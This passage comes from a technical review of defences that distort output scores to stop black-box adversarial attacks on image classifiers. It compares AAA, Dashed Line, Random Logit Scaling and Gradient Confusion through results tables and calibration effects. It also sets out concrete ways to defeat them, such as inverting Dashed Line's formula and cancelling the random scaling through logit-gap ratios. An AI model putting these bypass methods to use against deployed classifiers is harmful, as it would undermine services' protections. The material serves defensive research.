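Suppose the true margin is 5.0, which falls on the low branch, so the service reports 0.30. If the attacker lowers the true margin to 4.9, it falls on the high branch and the service reports 5.23. At 4.7, it is back on the low branch and the service reports 0.39. Both changes are progress, but both raise the reported margin above 0.30, so an attacker who accepts only lower reported margins stays at 5.0. Trying to increase the reported margin doesn't help either, because the attacker then gets stuck on the high branch, where a larger reported margin means a larger true one.

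Fu and colleagues proved a result for a version that picks the high branch at random with probability p. If each step changes the true margin by less than ε and the image starts with a margin of at least τ, a standard attack succeeds with probability at most

p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋,

even with unlimited queries. For τ = 6, ε = 0.5 and p = ½, this is about 1 in 2,000. In practice, the standard attack succeeded far more often, on almost a quarter of images for one network, so the assumptions probably don't hold for many images.

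Fu and colleagues point out a serious flaw in the random version. An attacker can submit the same image until both answers appear, which takes three queries on average when p is one half (the paper gives five). The larger answer comes from the high branch, which the attacker can follow safely. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend the fixed strips, which always give the same answer for the same image.

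The tests of the defences used 1,000 ImageNet images that each undefended network classified correctly. Square Attack had 2,500 queries per image and an L-infinity budget of 0.05, or about 13 levels. The table gives the accuracy of one network, RegNet-Y, under four versions of the attack.

| How the attack accepts changes | No defence | AAA, linear | AAA, smooth | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
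| Only if the reported margin falls | 3.1% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| Also accepts half of the worse changes | 32.4% | 76.7% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Simulated annealing | 61.5% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |
| Reverses direction when stuck | 6.9% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |

Reversing direction broke the linear version of AAA but not Dashed Line. The hardest attack for Dashed Line was simulated annealing, which accepts worse images often at first and less often as the search goes on. The linear version of AAA did slightly better than Dashed Line against that attack, at 68.5% to 66.3%. But a defender has to plan for the attack that works best against the chosen defence, and by that measure Dashed Line is far ahead of both versions of AAA. It also had the best worst-case result on the other two networks tested, at 60.9% and 81.4%.

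The 66.3% is only an upper limit on Dashed Line's accuracy under attack, and the true figure may be much lower. Simulated annealing is a poor attack even on the undefended network, where it left accuracy at 61.5%, while the standard attack left it at 3.1%. Dashed Line therefore added less than five points against simulated annealing, the attack that determines its worst case. Fu and colleagues describe the result as an equilibrium between attacker and defender, but this holds only among the four attacks in the table.

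An attacker who knows τ and h could do much better. Within an interval, the low branch gives values up to b + hτ and the high branch gives values above it, so this attacker can tell which branch produced an answer, although Fu and colleagues say otherwise. A reported margin of 0.30 must come from the low branch, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.30)/0.3 = 5.0. A reported margin of 5.23 must come from the high branch, so the true margin is (5.23 − 1.8)/0.7 = 4.9. The attacker can recover every true margin this way and run the standard attack as if there were no defence. The published tests do not include this attack. A service could keep τ and h secret, but an attacker might be able to estimate them from the jumps in its replies.

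### Scaling every logit by a random number

Random Logit Scaling, the defence proposed by Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies all the logits by a positive random number m before each reply. If two classes originally had scores pᵢ and pⱼ, their new scores satisfy

p′ᵢ/p′ⱼ = (pᵢ/pⱼ)ᵐ.

The defence keeps the classes in the same order, so it never changes the label. But the margin varies randomly between queries, so an attacker may keep a bad change because m happened to be small, or reject a good one because m was large.

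On CIFAR-10, with m drawn evenly between 0.5 and 1,000, the defence reduced Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 43.05%. Averaging 100 replies per image raised the success rate to 73.24%, using about 2,000 queries per success. Dashtbani and colleagues accept that enough repeated queries can remove the effect of the randomness, but note that the repetition makes an attack easier to detect.

It seems an attacker can remove m without repeating any queries. In the defence's threat model, the service returns the scaled logits. If the three highest true logits are 8, 5 and 2, the gap between the first and second divided by the gap between the first and third is 3/6, or 0.5. Multiplying all three logits by m multiplies both gaps by m, which leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio reaches zero exactly when the top two classes tie, so an attacker could try to reduce it instead of the margin. The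 adaptive tests used averaging, so they do not show how well the defence would withstand this attack. If the service returns only scores, the attacker can compute the same ratio from the logarithms of the scores, unless m is so large that the scores become ones and zeros.

### Choosing the most misleading scores

Gradient Confusion, from Javeri and colleagues, uses the model's own gradients to decide how to mislead the attacker. Let f be the true gap between the top two scores and f̃ the gap that the attacker sees. For each image, the defence looks for scores ỹ that make the inner product

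⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩

as small as possible, while keeping the total change in the scores, ‖y − ỹ‖₁, within a limit ξ. A negative inner product would mean that a small step along the attacker's apparent slope moves the image away from the decision boundary.

The defence cannot solve this problem exactly, because the slope of the false scores depends on the scores it is trying to choose. Javeri and colleagues approximate the solution using the Jacobian, a table of how much each logit changes with each pixel value. They then rescale the scores to sum to one and restore the original top label if it has changed. The same image always gets the same reply, so an attacker has no noise to average out. For ImageNet, they optimise only 20 of the 1,000 scores to save time.

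The next table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 within 1,000 queries. The perturbation budgets were 1.0 in L2 and 0.05 in L-infinity, both larger than usual.

| Attack | No defence | AAA, smooth | Random Logit Scaling | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, L2 | 87.76% | 9.77% | 12.76% | 4.15% |
| Square, L-infinity | 99.38% | 43.41% | 47.31% | 30.71% |
| SignHunter, L-infinity | 98.97% | 32.09% | 21.06% | 14.53% |
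| Bandit, L-infinity | 98.03% | 38.08% | 25.11% | 28.12% |

Gradient Confusion did best against three of these four attacks. Its lead was less consistent on ImageNet, where Square Attack in L-infinity succeeded against a ViT-B/16 network 33.83% of the time with Gradient Confusion and 26.74% with AAA.

Javeri and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16, one that averages ten replies and one that uses the Pendulum method. The more successful of the two beat AAA 40.53% of the time, Random Logit Scaling 36.19% and Gradient Confusion 30.12%. The adaptive attacks were meant to improve on the ordinary Square Attack, but that attack had beaten Gradient Confusion more often on the same network, 33.83% of the time. This suggests that the adaptive attacks did not suit Gradient Confusion. Averaging doesn't help against it because all ten replies are identical. Gradient Confusion's worst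 result was still better than those of the other two defences, but nobody has yet reported an attack designed specifically for it.

The defence's effect on the slope is also small enough that a more patient attacker might still succeed. Over 100 steps on ten CIFAR-10 images, the apparent slope differed from the true one by about 25 to 28 degrees on average. An attacker who follows a slope that is 28 degrees off still makes about 88% of the possible progress with each small step. A random search with very small steps wrongly accepts or rejects a step in θ/180 of cases when the error is θ degrees, which is about 15% here. Errors this small should slow a search without stopping it, so they do not fully explain the large drop in success. Tests with more than 1,000 queries would show how much of the protection lasts.

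An attacker could reverse the simple formula used by Dashed Line, but would need the model's Jacobian to reproduce Gradient Confusion's distortion. Without the weights, the attacker could only approximate the Jacobian with a substitute model.

### What honest users receive

Anyone who relies on the scores gets the same false numbers as the attacker. In a two-class model, a margin of 5.0 corresponds to a confidence of 99.3%. Dashed Line would change that margin to 0.30, lowering the reported confidence to 57%. For a slightly different picture with a margin of 4.9, the reported confidence would be over 99%. Fu and colleagues recommend stronger distortion only where exact scores matter less.

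Random Logit Scaling multiplies a model's logits by a random number m, so the same picture can get different confidence scores. If the true confidence is 60% in a two-class model, m = 0.5 gives 55% and m = 10 gives 98%. With m drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 10, about 95% of replies overstate the model's confidence. Dashtbani and colleagues warn that this could be harmful in medical applications or in systems that use low confidence to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

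Javeri and colleagues compared the distortion on 1,000 ImageNet images by adding up the absolute changes in all the scores. The average was 0.28 for AAA, 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling and 0.58 for Gradient Confusion. A total of 0.58 means that 0.29 of the probability moved between classes, as when a score falls from 0.90 to 0.61. Gradient Confusion's average is above the limit of 0.5 set for ξ, probably because the defence rescales the scores and corrects the label after applying the limit. It also takes about 15% more computing time per image.

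Chen and colleagues have a reply to this objection. They argue that altered scores can be more useful than the originals, because neural networks often misstate their confidence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of its predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. AAA looks for logits z that minimise

|margin(z) − target margin| + β|confidence(z) − calibrated confidence|.

The calibrated confidence comes from temperature scaling, which divides the original logits by a constant chosen on separate test images. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 3.52% to 2.46% on CIFAR-10, from 5.42% to 4.30% on one ImageNet network, and from 8.37% to 7.38% on another. Dashtbani and colleagues also found that the smooth version of AAA reduced the gap on a different CIFAR-10 network, from 2.68% to 2.20%. Random Logit Scaling increased it to between 4.0% and 4.5%.

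The reply shows that a defence can mislead attackers without making confidence less accurate on average. But the improvement in confidence comes from the calibration step, which a service could use without reversing any slopes. Misleading attackers also conflicts with reporting accurate confidence. A reported margin of 0.1 limits the top score to about 52%, even if the calibrated confidence is 99%. Chen and colleagues found that stronger defence settings tended to increase the calibration error.

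### Why the attacker can ignore the scores

A label-only attack doesn't use scores, so it avoids false ones however well designed they are. Fu and colleagues say that Dashed Line "neither helps nor harms" against such attacks, and Dashtbani and colleagues say that their method has limited effectiveness against them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in AAA, and add that it does not stop transferred attacks either.

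They considered this acceptable because label-only attacks needed thousands of queries, while score-based attacks needed dozens. That difference has since narrowed. The label-only method of Liu and colleagues typically needed only 36 queries, so an attacker with a method like it has little reason to make thousands of queries to work around false scores.

A service whose users don't need scores can therefore return only labels, which gives attackers no more information than altered scores would and doesn't mislead anyone. False scores make more sense when users need some indication of confidence and the likely attackers use standard score-based tools. Of the four label-preserving methods, AAA has the best evidence that its scores remain useful on average, but an attacker can defeat much of its protection just by reversing the direction of the search.
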